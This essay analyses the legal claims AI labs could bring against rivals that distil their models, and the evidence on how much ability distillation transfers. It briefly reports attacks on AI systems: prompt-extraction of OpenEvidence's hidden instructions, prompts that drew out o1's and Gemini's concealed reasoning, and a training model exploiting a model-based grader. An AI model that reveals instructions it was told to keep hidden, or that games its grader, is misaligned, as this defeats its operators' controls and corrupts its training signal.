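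The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Dowling v. United States* (1985), in which prosecutors had charged Paul Dowling with transporting stolen goods after he sold bootleg Elvis Presley records by post. The Court held that the records were not stolen goods, partly because someone who infringes a copyright does not wholly deprive the owner of its use. But Congress has sometimes used the word "theft" more broadly. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made it a crime, under the heading "theft of trade secrets", to copy a trade secret without authorisation, even if the owner keeps the original.

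Officials who accuse the Chinese labs of theft are using the word in a recognised legal sense if the labs took a trade secret. Otherwise, they are using it loosely to describe a breach of contract, or conduct that may be legal.

### The free-riding argument

OpenAI's letter to Congress accused DeepSeek of free-riding, which is a different complaint. Just Security gives the economic case for it, and the full argument runs roughly as follows:

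1. Building a frontier model costs billions of dollars.
2. A lab can earn that money back only if customers can't get the same abilities more cheaply elsewhere.
3. A distiller acquires some of those abilities for a small fraction of the cost and then competes with the lab.
4. If courts allow this, labs will have less reason to build frontier models.
5. A company therefore acts wrongfully, and should be liable, when it profits from a competitor's investment in this way.

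The argument applies to xAI as much as to DeepSeek, because it does not depend on nationality or fake accounts. Its last step is the weakest, because companies constantly profit from their competitors' investments, and the law often encourages them to. Generic drug makers, for example, rely on clinical trials that someone else paid for.

The classic legal statement of the argument is the Supreme Court's 1918 decision in *International News Service v. Associated Press*. Both agencies sold news to papers across the United States. During the First World War, Britain and France barred International News Service (INS) from their telegraph cables, so it copied Associated Press (AP) reports from bulletin boards and early editions on the East Coast and wired them to its own customers. Some of those customers could print the reports as early as AP's papers in the West did. The majority held that a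 news agency had a kind of property right in fresh news against its competitors, though not against the public, and condemned INS for trying "to reap where it has not sown".

AP had also accused INS of bribing newspaper employees and persuading AP members to break the association's rules. A lower court had forbidden both practices, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether the copying was wrong even when INS got the news from a public bulletin board. OpenAI would need the same kind of ruling against a distiller that had bought its answers openly.

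It would have trouble getting one today. In 1938 the Supreme Court ended the general federal common law on which the INS decision rested, so the decision no longer binds any court. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) the Court held that the effort of compiling a telephone directory did not by itself earn copyright protection. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against the NBA in *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), a case about a pager that reported basketball scores, but it kept a narrow version of the INS rule. Under that version, a claimant must have gathered time-sensitive information at a cost, and a direct competitor must be free-riding on it so heavily that the existence or quality of the claimant's product is threatened.

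OpenAI could show that it spent heavily and that xAI competes with it directly. But an answer to a mathematics problem will be as useful next month as it is today, even if a lead over competitors fades quickly. OpenAI has also kept releasing better models through two years of alleged distillation, so it is hard to argue that distillation threatens ChatGPT's existence.

Federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that are copyright claims in substance. This doctrine, called preemption, defeats most modern free-riding claims, and OpenAI has benefited from it. In December 2025 a federal court relied on preemption to dismiss the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles, as Sookman explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025). Ziff Davis could still sue for copyright infringement. A lab probably could not sue for infringement over text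 its model wrote, but Henderson and Lemley point out that preemption often applies even to material that nobody owns.

The labs therefore need to allege a more specific wrong than free-riding. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, separates how a distiller got the answers from what it did with them, because different laws apply to each.

### Breach of contract

The labs most often complain that distillers broke their terms. To win such a case in California, where OpenAI is based, a company must prove that it had a contract with the defendant, that it kept its own side of the agreement, that the defendant broke the contract, and that the breach harmed the company.

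An xAI engineer who opened an OpenAI account probably entered a contract with OpenAI. According to Henderson and Lemley, most American courts enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking, and may enforce terms linked beside a sign-in button, as ChatGPT's are. If the engineer used a personal account, OpenAI would also have to show that the engineer was acting for xAI.

A contract binds only the people who made it, so OpenAI probably has no contract claim over ChatGPT answers that xAI found already posted online. The case against the Chinese labs has a similar gap where they used relay services, because the reseller holds the account and the lab may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could sue the reseller, or accuse the lab of inducing the reseller's breach. Lab employees who opened accounts under false names are in a weaker position, because using a false name doesn't release them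 from the terms they accepted.

#### Conflict with copyright law

Even a valid contract may fail if it conflicts with copyright law. Courts disagree about when this happens, and three decisions show the range.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online, although the licence in the box forbade commercial use. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only the parties to it. OpenAI would rely heavily on this case, because it too sells something it probably can't copyright, under a contract that restricts how buyers use it.

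The New York appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was really an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley think distillation presents almost exactly the same situation.

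*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) is awkward for both Musk and OpenAI. Musk's social network, X, sued a company that collected public posts from the site and sold them. Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, held that X was trying to create a private copyright system through terms it had imposed on hundreds of millions of users. X did not own the posts, and enforcing its terms would have taken away the public's right to make fair use of them. Henderson and Lemley argue that a ban on training competing models fails for the same reasons, and add that OpenAI tells its customers they own the output.

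OpenAI can reasonably answer that anyone could read the posts Bright Data collected without logging in, whereas its models generate answers on request for account holders, at OpenAI's expense. Other judges in San Francisco are also free to disagree with Alsup. He said he was not concerned with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies, but xAI would fall outside his reasoning only if it had negotiated its access rather than clicked through the standard terms.

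In a current case, the legal-research company Fastcase alleges that a startup called Alexi used data licensed from it to train a competing product, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). Alexi denies breaking the licence. If Fastcase wins, the labs could have more success against business customers that had signed individual agreements, but perhaps not against holders of ordinary accounts.

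Competition law is another obstacle. A company can generally refuse to deal with a rival, but Henderson and Lemley note that courts are more suspicious when a company agrees to deal only if the customer does not compete. They think bans on competing models are less likely to survive than bans on harmful uses.

#### Damages

OpenAI might win and still recover little. Even with xAI's records, it would struggle to prove how much business it lost because xAI trained on its answers. The May 2025 version of its business contract also capped damages at a year's payments, which might be tens of dollars for ten thousand answers. But the cap did not cover wilful misconduct, and a lab that knew about the ban and ignored it would probably have acted wilfully.

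An order to delete the student model would be worth far more. LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks* reports that Fastcase's complaint seeks the destruction of Alexi's trained data and model weights. A judge might hesitate to order this if the disputed answers were a tiny part of the training data, as they may have been at xAI.

### Trade secrets

A trade-secret case could justify the word "theft", but it would be harder to win. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal law that lets companies sue, the owner must show that the information is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The defendant must also have acquired the secret by improper means, or used it knowing that someone else had. Improper means include bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of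 secrecy and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering, which is studying a lawfully obtained product to work out how it was made.

The first problem is identifying the secret. The model's parameters are secret, but a distiller doesn't get them. Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers, and *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a comment on British and European law, calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat those answers as confidential.

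The trade secret could also be everything the model has learned, which a distiller extracts one answer at a time. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes this theory and contrasts distillation with taking apart a finished product. But a company has to tell the court fairly precisely what its secret is, and "everything the model has learned" doesn't do that.

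The best precedent for the labs is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife sold access to a database of life-insurance premiums and let the public request individual quotes for free. Its competitors hired a hacker, who used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020 the appeals court in Atlanta held that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database, even though each quote was free. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitors had done this.

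The scale of the copying in *Compulife* is similar to what Anthropic alleges against Alibaba. But Compulife's competitors could reconstruct a large part of its database from the quotes, while nobody can reconstruct Claude's parameters from its answers, however many they collect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, therefore considers the case the outer limit of the trade-secret argument and doubts that it covers distillation. The case would be even less useful against xAI if Musk's "partly" meant a few thousand answers, which is closer to requesting some quotes by hand.

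Reasoning traces that a lab hides from its customers would more plausibly count as secret. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained full hidden traces. The reasoning that DeepSeek allegedly collected from Claude does not clearly qualify, because Claude wrote it out on request. Google's report that people tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning is more relevant, though Google did not attribute that campaign to a Chinese lab.

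Toner also suggested in her Senate testimony that a distiller might recreate a competitor's secret training data. She cited Camilla Hrdy's 2025 article *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* for the legal questions. In another 2025 article, Hrdy argued against enforcing the bans on reverse engineering in AI companies' contracts.

#### Were the means improper?

If xAI bought answers through an ordinary account and studied them to improve its own model, it has a strong claim to the reverse-engineering exception. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* disagrees, arguing that the exception protects people who own a product outright, not customers who accept conditions and then break them. But a promise not to compete is different from a promise to keep something secret. OpenAI's customers may generally publish the answers they receive, so training on those answers does not obviously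 break a duty of secrecy.

The Chinese labs have a much weaker defence here, because a fake account is a misrepresentation, which the statute lists as an improper means. But the labs would still be liable only if they used the accounts to obtain a secret, and an answer that any paying customer could get does not become secret because the person who asked for it lied about where they live.

#### The OpenEvidence cases

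OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, brought the suits that came closest to testing these questions. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials, impersonated a medical provider in Florida, and written prompts to make the system reveal its hidden instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). OpenEvidence dropped the case that October, after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. It said it would pursue the allegations in a separate suit against Doximity.

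In that suit, the defendants argued that instructions anyone could obtain by asking were not secret. OpenEvidence then withdrew its trade-secret and copyright claims, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt‑Injection, Model Extraction*. Its contract claims survived a later attempt to dismiss them, which is encouraging for the labs, although claims that survive that stage can still fail.

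A third case was closer to distillation. OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of asking its system more than 600 carefully chosen questions and using the answers to build an imitation. It sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but did not accuse Veracity of taking trade secrets. The companies settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025), so the court never decided whether the alleged copying was lawful.

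### Copyright

A lab suing for copyright infringement must own a copyright in the text and show that the defendant copied its original expression. American copyright law requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025, so text written by a language model alone has no copyright. If a customer contributes enough to an answer to count as its author, the copyright belongs to the customer. OpenAI also assigns its customers whatever rights it has in ChatGPT's answers, so it would struggle to sue xAI or DeepSeek for copying them.

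Even if a lab owned its model's answers, a rival that trained on them could claim fair use. Monash University's *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to two cases, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, in which courts allowed companies to copy software to learn how it worked. In 2025, though, a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of a competitor's legal summaries when it trained a research tool on them. Ross appealed. But people had written those summaries, so they had copyright protection.

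The US government made it harder to object to the training itself when the Justice Department argued on 1 September 2026, in the *New York Times*' case against OpenAI, that training on copyrighted text is fair use. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) contrasts this with the security agencies' accusation the following week that Chinese labs had made a "malicious" attack by training on American models' output. The agencies can reply that they object to the fake accounts, but that would not make the training itself theft.

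### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is more promising for the labs because it concerns access. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, to obtain information. A company suing under it usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, had taken money to search a licence-plate database. This broke his department's rules, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, if xAI had a valid OpenAI account, it did not commit computer fraud, even if it used the answers for a forbidden purpose.

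On computer fraud, *hiQ v. LinkedIn* is even more helpful to people who collect public data. In 2022 the federal appeals court for California found that hiQ, which copied public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not accessed them without authorisation, since anyone could see them. Later that year a lower court held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts its contractors created, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. The labs could similarly fail to prove computer fraud and still win on contract.

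A paid AI service differs from a public web page because the company decides who gets an account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. Breaking the terms of use alone would not have been enough. Sokhansanj, like Just Security, favors the CFAA over trade-secret law for claims against the Chinese labs, which allegedly used false credentials and opened new accounts when the US companies closed old ones.

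The Supreme Court left open whether a ban written only in a contract can make access unauthorised, so a Chinese customer whom nobody had blocked might have a defence. The Court also suggested that only technical losses count, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion. Anthropic might therefore recover what it spent tracing the fake accounts, but probably not the value of what MiniMax's model learned.

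xAI could be in more danger from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Musk's testimony does not suggest that xAI got round any block at OpenAI. But if the press reports about its use of Claude after Anthropic's ban are right, the facts would resemble *Power Ventures*, and xAI would face much the same claim as the Chinese labs.

### What the admission is worth in court

OpenAI could use Musk's testimony against xAI, even though he gave it in a different lawsuit. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements as hearsay, but the Federal Rules of Evidence allow statements by a company's officer about matters within his job. OpenAI generally wouldn't have to prove that Musk knew the details personally. xAI could still dispute the admission, and its engineers could testify that "partly" referred to a small experiment or to grading.

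If OpenAI sued xAI, Musk's sworn admission that xAI used OpenAI's models would be valuable evidence, because it is difficult to prove what went into a model by examining the finished product. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes how this obstructs companies that suspect a competitor of using their information. xAI had a related difficulty in its own trade-secret suit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the suit failed because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets.

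Musk's admission would help OpenAI most with a contract claim, because it is evidence of a breach, though OpenAI would still have to show that xAI had accepted its terms and caused it a loss. It would help much less with a trade-secret claim, because it doesn't identify a secret or an improper means of obtaining one. It would add almost nothing to a computer fraud claim, because Musk did not say how xAI got access. It would not help with a copyright claim, because OpenAI has no copyright to assert.

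#### Is common practice a defence?

The accused Chinese labs might cite Musk's remark that generally all the AI companies distil one another's models. This argument has some basis in trade-secret law, because judges have sometimes defined improper means by the accepted standards of commercial morality. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), two photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant and took pictures for an unnamed client. They broke no aviation law and did not trespass, but the court still found their method improper. It also refused to set the standard by what competitors were willing to do.

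Evidence of industry custom might therefore help a lab that openly bought answers and trained on them. It would do little for a lab that used fake accounts, because the statute lists misrepresentation, however common the practice is. Musk would also be a poor witness to the custom at other labs. In a contract case, judges use industry custom mainly to interpret unclear wording, and a ban on developing competing models is fairly clear.

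#### Does it matter that OpenAI has not sued xAI?

No general rule requires a company to sue everyone who wrongs it before it can sue anyone, so if OpenAI sued DeepSeek, DeepSeek could not defeat the claim by pointing out that OpenAI had not sued xAI. DeepSeek would have a better defense if it could show that OpenAI had itself distilled competitors' models, though Musk's testimony is not evidence that it did. A court can refuse some remedies to a claimant whose own misconduct is closely connected to the dispute.

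OpenAI's inaction could matter more in a trade-secret case, where it must show that it took reasonable, though not perfect, steps to protect the secret. OpenAI could point to the accounts it has closed and the reasoning traces it hides. But if it had known for years that xAI was taking the alleged secret and had done nothing, a defendant could argue that OpenAI never treated it as a secret. Nobody has shown that OpenAI knew before the trial.

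xAI might argue that OpenAI had waived its rights by waiting. That would be difficult, because waiver generally requires a deliberate decision to give up a known right, and OpenAI's terms for individuals provide that a failure to enforce them is not a waiver.

The time limits are a more practical defence, and Musk lost his own case because of them. California allows four years to sue on a written contract. The federal trade-secret law allows three years from when the owner discovered the misappropriation, or should have, and the CFAA allows two years from the act or from the discovery of the damage. OpenAI would probably say that it discovered the distillation through Musk's testimony. xAI could reply that the screenshot of Grok citing OpenAI's policy put OpenAI on notice in December 2023, in which case the three years for any trade-secret claim about that early version of Grok would run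 out in December 2026.

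## How much of a lab's lead distillation transfers

A court that held xAI or DeepSeek liable would still have to work out how much the company had gained from a rival's answers. The free-riding argument depends on the gain being large, but nobody outside the labs has measured it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that regards Chinese distillation as a serious threat, said in June 2026 that measuring distillation's effect directly would require training a Chinese lab's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The public evidence therefore comes from smaller experiments and from estimates based on the alleged campaigns.

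### Copying style and copying skill

Evidence from 2023 suggested that training on a rival model's answers transferred little of its ability. Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters often liked these models' answers as much as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style. Increasing a 13-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data from 25 million to 150 million tokens hardly changed its scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics.

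Those students were weak models by later standards and learned mainly from ordinary chatbot answers. By late 2024, researchers could start from much stronger models and collect long worked solutions to problems with checkable answers.

In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University distilled OpenAI's o1 models. Reuters described their experiment with about 5,000 selected answers, but they also ran a larger one, training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of worked solutions from o1 models. OpenAI hid the models' real reasoning traces, so the researchers had to write prompts that got the models to show their working. The Qwen model they trained solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school pupils, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12.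 The researchers finished about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

The result is less impressive than it sounds. A difference of one problem in thirty could be luck, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) pointed out that the teacher was o1-mini, which solved 21 of the thirty. The student was still well behind. The comparison also leaves out the student's score before training, so it doesn't show how much training helped.

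In the smaller experiment, which used only answers to mathematics problems, the researchers did test the student, a general Qwen model, before and after training. Its scores on two tests of general answer quality rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. But its score fell from 10.6 to 10.4 on a test of short factual questions, and from 69.1 to 62.7 on a Chinese test of factual accuracy. The student had learned to answer more carefully without learning more facts, which is close to the 2023 finding.

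*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison for mathematics. Training a Qwen model on 1,000 of Gemini's answers raised its AIME score from about 27% to 50%. A thousand examples can therefore make a difference if the model being trained is already capable.

Jiang's experiment gives reason to doubt that distillation always helps. Even the student that saw the teacher's working scored only 67.8% in mathematics. Alibaba had reported 75.5% for the same model, before Jiang's training, on the larger collection from which the test problems come. The test set-ups differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but distillation may not have improved the student's mathematics at all, and training on bare answers may have made it much worse.

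Jiang also trained a student on the teacher's answers after another model had heavily reworded them. That student scored 69.4%, slightly higher than the one trained on the original wording. Unlike the student models of 2023, it seems to have learned from the steps of the solutions rather than their style.

### Learning from a teacher or learning alone

The best evidence that distillation can transfer real ability comes from DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2025). DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and trained another copy by reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 47.0% for the other.

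DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the results.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
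| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model with about a twentieth of R1's parameters kept most of R1's score in competition mathematics. The two models differ much less in running costs than in size, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. The smallest distilled model kept much less of R1's score.

This was a favourable test for distillation because DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1. It could read R1's full reasoning traces and throw out bad ones, whereas a company buying answers from OpenAI usually cannot see the real traces. DeepSeek trained the students on R1's text alone, although Epoch AI says they also had access to R1's probabilities, which no outsider would get.

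It was also an unfavourable test for reinforcement learning, because small models have trouble finding good methods on their own. DeepSeek had much better results with the base version of V3, the large model underneath R1. It used reinforcement learning alone to raise that model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, and called the result R1-Zero.

Comparing R1-Zero with R1 helps show how much OpenAI's answers could have contributed to R1. DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations and several more training stages to produce the final R1, but the AIME score rose by only about two points, to 79.8%. If some of those conversations had secretly come from OpenAI, they could account for little of R1's mathematical ability. They could account for more of its ability to follow instructions, because the score on one test of that ability rose from 46.6% in R1-Zero to 83.3% in R1.

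That argument relies on DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero, although other labs have since got good results with its recipe. It also doesn't account for what V3 had already learned from its training data, which DeepSeek says included a great deal of mathematical and programming text with reasoning in it, as well as OpenAI answers already on the web. Reinforcement learning could build on both.

A teacher model therefore helps a company with a small model a lot, but helps less if the company has a large model and plenty of computing power, at least on problems whose answers software can check. DeepSeek and xAI are both closer to the second case.

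### Why a few thousand examples can matter

A small set of good examples can still help a large lab, because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question. Software gave each answer a reward r_i, and the training then compared it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

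The training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, A_i is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

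If the model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

If a model's success rate p on some kind of problem is 0.1%, 1.6% of the questions are useful for training, and at p = 10%, 81% are. So if a few thousand of a rival's answers raised p from 0.1% to 10%, about fifty times as many questions would be useful. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a tiny amount of data can have a large effect. The data isn't enough on its own, though, because the lab must still generate and check all the attempts itself.

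*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by Beren Millidge of the American AI company Zyphra, argues that labs can manage without a teacher model's help. A lab can have its own model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successes and repeat, though this uses more computing power. Millidge adds that getting the first successes is rarely as hard as building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on and checking the results reliably. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so Millidge knows the practice first-hand but has an interest in defending it.

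His argument is weaker for tasks without an automatic check. DeepSeek conceded in its R1 paper that reliable rewards are hard to construct for writing, and that a model in training may learn to exploit a grader that is itself a model. CNAS gives the example of a model translating a large program into another programming language while keeping every feature working. Judging whether it succeeded takes a very capable grader. A lab that lacks one would gain a lot from using a rival's model, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, among other things.

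### The size and price of the alleged campaigns

Anthropic published how many exchanges it attributes to each Chinese lab, but not how long they were. The table uses those counts to give two estimates of the amount of text and its price. The first assumes 2,000 tokens per exchange. The second assumes 10,000 to 25,000, the range Nathan Lambert suggested in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). Lambert trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. Both estimates assume $15 per million tokens.

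| Lab | Alleged exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Price | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 each | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500 | 1.5–3.75 billion | $22,500–$56,250 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 | 34–85 billion | $0.5–1.3 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 | 130–325 billion | $2.0–4.9 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | $864,000 | 288–720 billion | $4.3–10.8 million |

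These are rough figures. Lambert's range is probably more realistic for MiniMax and Alibaba, because an AI coding agent can read and write a lot of text in one exchange. But providers usually charge less for the text a customer sends than for the text the model writes, which would lower the price. The counts also cover only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected.

Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, because it provides too little data. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. MiniMax's 26 billion tokens would be about 0.2% of that, and even the highest estimate for Alibaba is about 5%.

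But labs mostly use a rival's answers for fine-tuning, which takes much less data. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. Lambert's group fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on 20 billion tokens. Even on the lower estimate, MiniMax collected more than either amount, and Lambert accepts that so much data could "meaningfully improve" a model.

He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That seems right for a lab that had already built R1, especially as some of the exchanges were for grading or politically sensitive questions. But the number of exchanges alone doesn't establish this, because if they were as long as he assumed, DeepSeek could have collected almost as many tokens as it used to distil R1 into Qwen.

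The security agencies complained that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 left out the distilled data. At these prices, buying 150,000 exchanges would have added at most 1% to that figure. The agencies could reply that the purchase price is irrelevant because Anthropic had to build Claude before anyone could buy its answers cheaply.

A Chinese lab that distills Claude saves roughly the difference in price and time between using Claude and hiring human experts, rather than the cost of building Claude. Millidge points out that American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields solve problems and write down their reasoning. A Chinese lab that lost access to Claude could hire experts too. Millidge says that models are vastly cheaper than people for this work and give much of the same quality.

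CNAS notes that China's industry for supplying such data is underdeveloped, and takes this as a sign that Chinese labs depend on American models. But access to those models could be what keeps the industry small, since Chinese labs have little reason to pay experts if Claude's answers are cheap and good enough. Interconnected, a separate newsletter on technology in the US and China, predicts that Chinese companies would meet the demand if it appeared.

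### What analysts make of the Chinese labs' dependence

Epoch AI asked whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could make up the difference. It guessed that distillation might cut the computing power they need severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

The evidence for this is patchy, as Epoch admits. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper bound. OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But smaller models do worse on some other tests, particularly those that depend on remembering facts. Even a threefold saving would help a lab short of chips, although it would leave most of a tenfold gap.

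Lambert, who is more sceptical, wrote in February that distillation wasn't a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because they had to do much of the work themselves. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, from the summer of 2026, he argued that distillation was becoming less important as labs spent more on reinforcement learning. He thought it most useful when a lab moved into a new area where American models were far ahead, such as research-level physics. He added that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that researchers have had trouble updating their methods to learn from newer models.

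He also thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Fable 5 had affected Moonshot's Kimi K3, given when the two models came out. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, however, reports that the security agencies list Fable 5 among 18 American models they say Moonshot distilled for its Kimi models. Moonshot might have used Fable 5 in the last weeks of training. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), and Moonshot could not have pretrained a model of that size on a few weeks of Fable 5's answers.

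Lambert wrote in *The distillation panic* that stopping Chinese labs from breaking through the protections on American models was important for keeping the US lead. This is compatible with his doubts about how much distillation helps, since even a modest benefit may be worth denying to a competitor.

CNAS argues for a larger effect, reasoning that the labs are technically skilled and in a fiercely competitive market, so if distillation were not helping them, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". This is good evidence that the labs expected to gain more than they spent, but they may not have spent much. If MiniMax paid between $390,000 and $5 million, a modest improvement would have justified the expense, so the campaigns don't show that its models depended on Claude.

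Anthropic, which knows more about the traffic than any of these analysts, gives distillation a larger role. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it wrote that Chinese labs had stayed close to American ones by exploiting loopholes in chip export controls and by distilling on a large scale. Anthropic can see from its logs what the labs asked Claude, but not how much worse their models would have been without the answers.

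| Who | Importance of distillation to the Chinese labs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA, CISA and FBI | "The core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy | The scale of the campaigns, and perhaps secret intelligence |
| A US official quoted by AsiaOne | The main reason they have narrowed the gap | None published |
| Anthropic | One of two ways they have stayed close | Its own logs |
| Epoch AI | Probably saves several times the computing power | Published experiments |
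| Toner | A clear boost, but probably not even the primary factor | Public information |
| Lambert | Useful, but not crucial | Experience of training open models |
| Two people familiar with Chinese developers, also quoted by AsiaOne | One factor beside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design | Knowledge of the developers' work |

Some of these judgements are compatible. A company could centre its fine-tuning on a rival's answers and still owe most of its model's ability to pretraining and reinforcement learning. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, bluntly calls distillation theft, but Just Security quotes him saying only that it is "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

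The US official and Toner contradict each other, and the public evidence favours Toner. R1-Zero shows that a lab with a strong base model can develop reasoning without a teacher, and the successful distillation experiments all started from students that were already capable. The government may have unpublished evidence, but to support the claim that distillation is the main reason, that evidence would have to cover how the Chinese labs trained their models, not just how many questions they asked.

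### Can a student overtake its teacher?

If a distilled model could never outperform the original, a lab that relied on distillation would always remain behind. Huang and colleagues warned of such a limit, and the White House said in an April 2026 memo that distilled models did not match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity ability of GLM 5.1, from the Chinese lab Z.AI.

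Lambert recalls that a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to how well Sonnet learned from Opus. A lab can also combine several teacher models, or use reinforcement learning to improve on what the student learned from them. Distillation can bring a lab closer to the leader, but the lab has to add something of its own to overtake it.

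### What the capability gap can't show

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

SCSP read values off Epoch's chart and estimated the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 that November. A later comparison put Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

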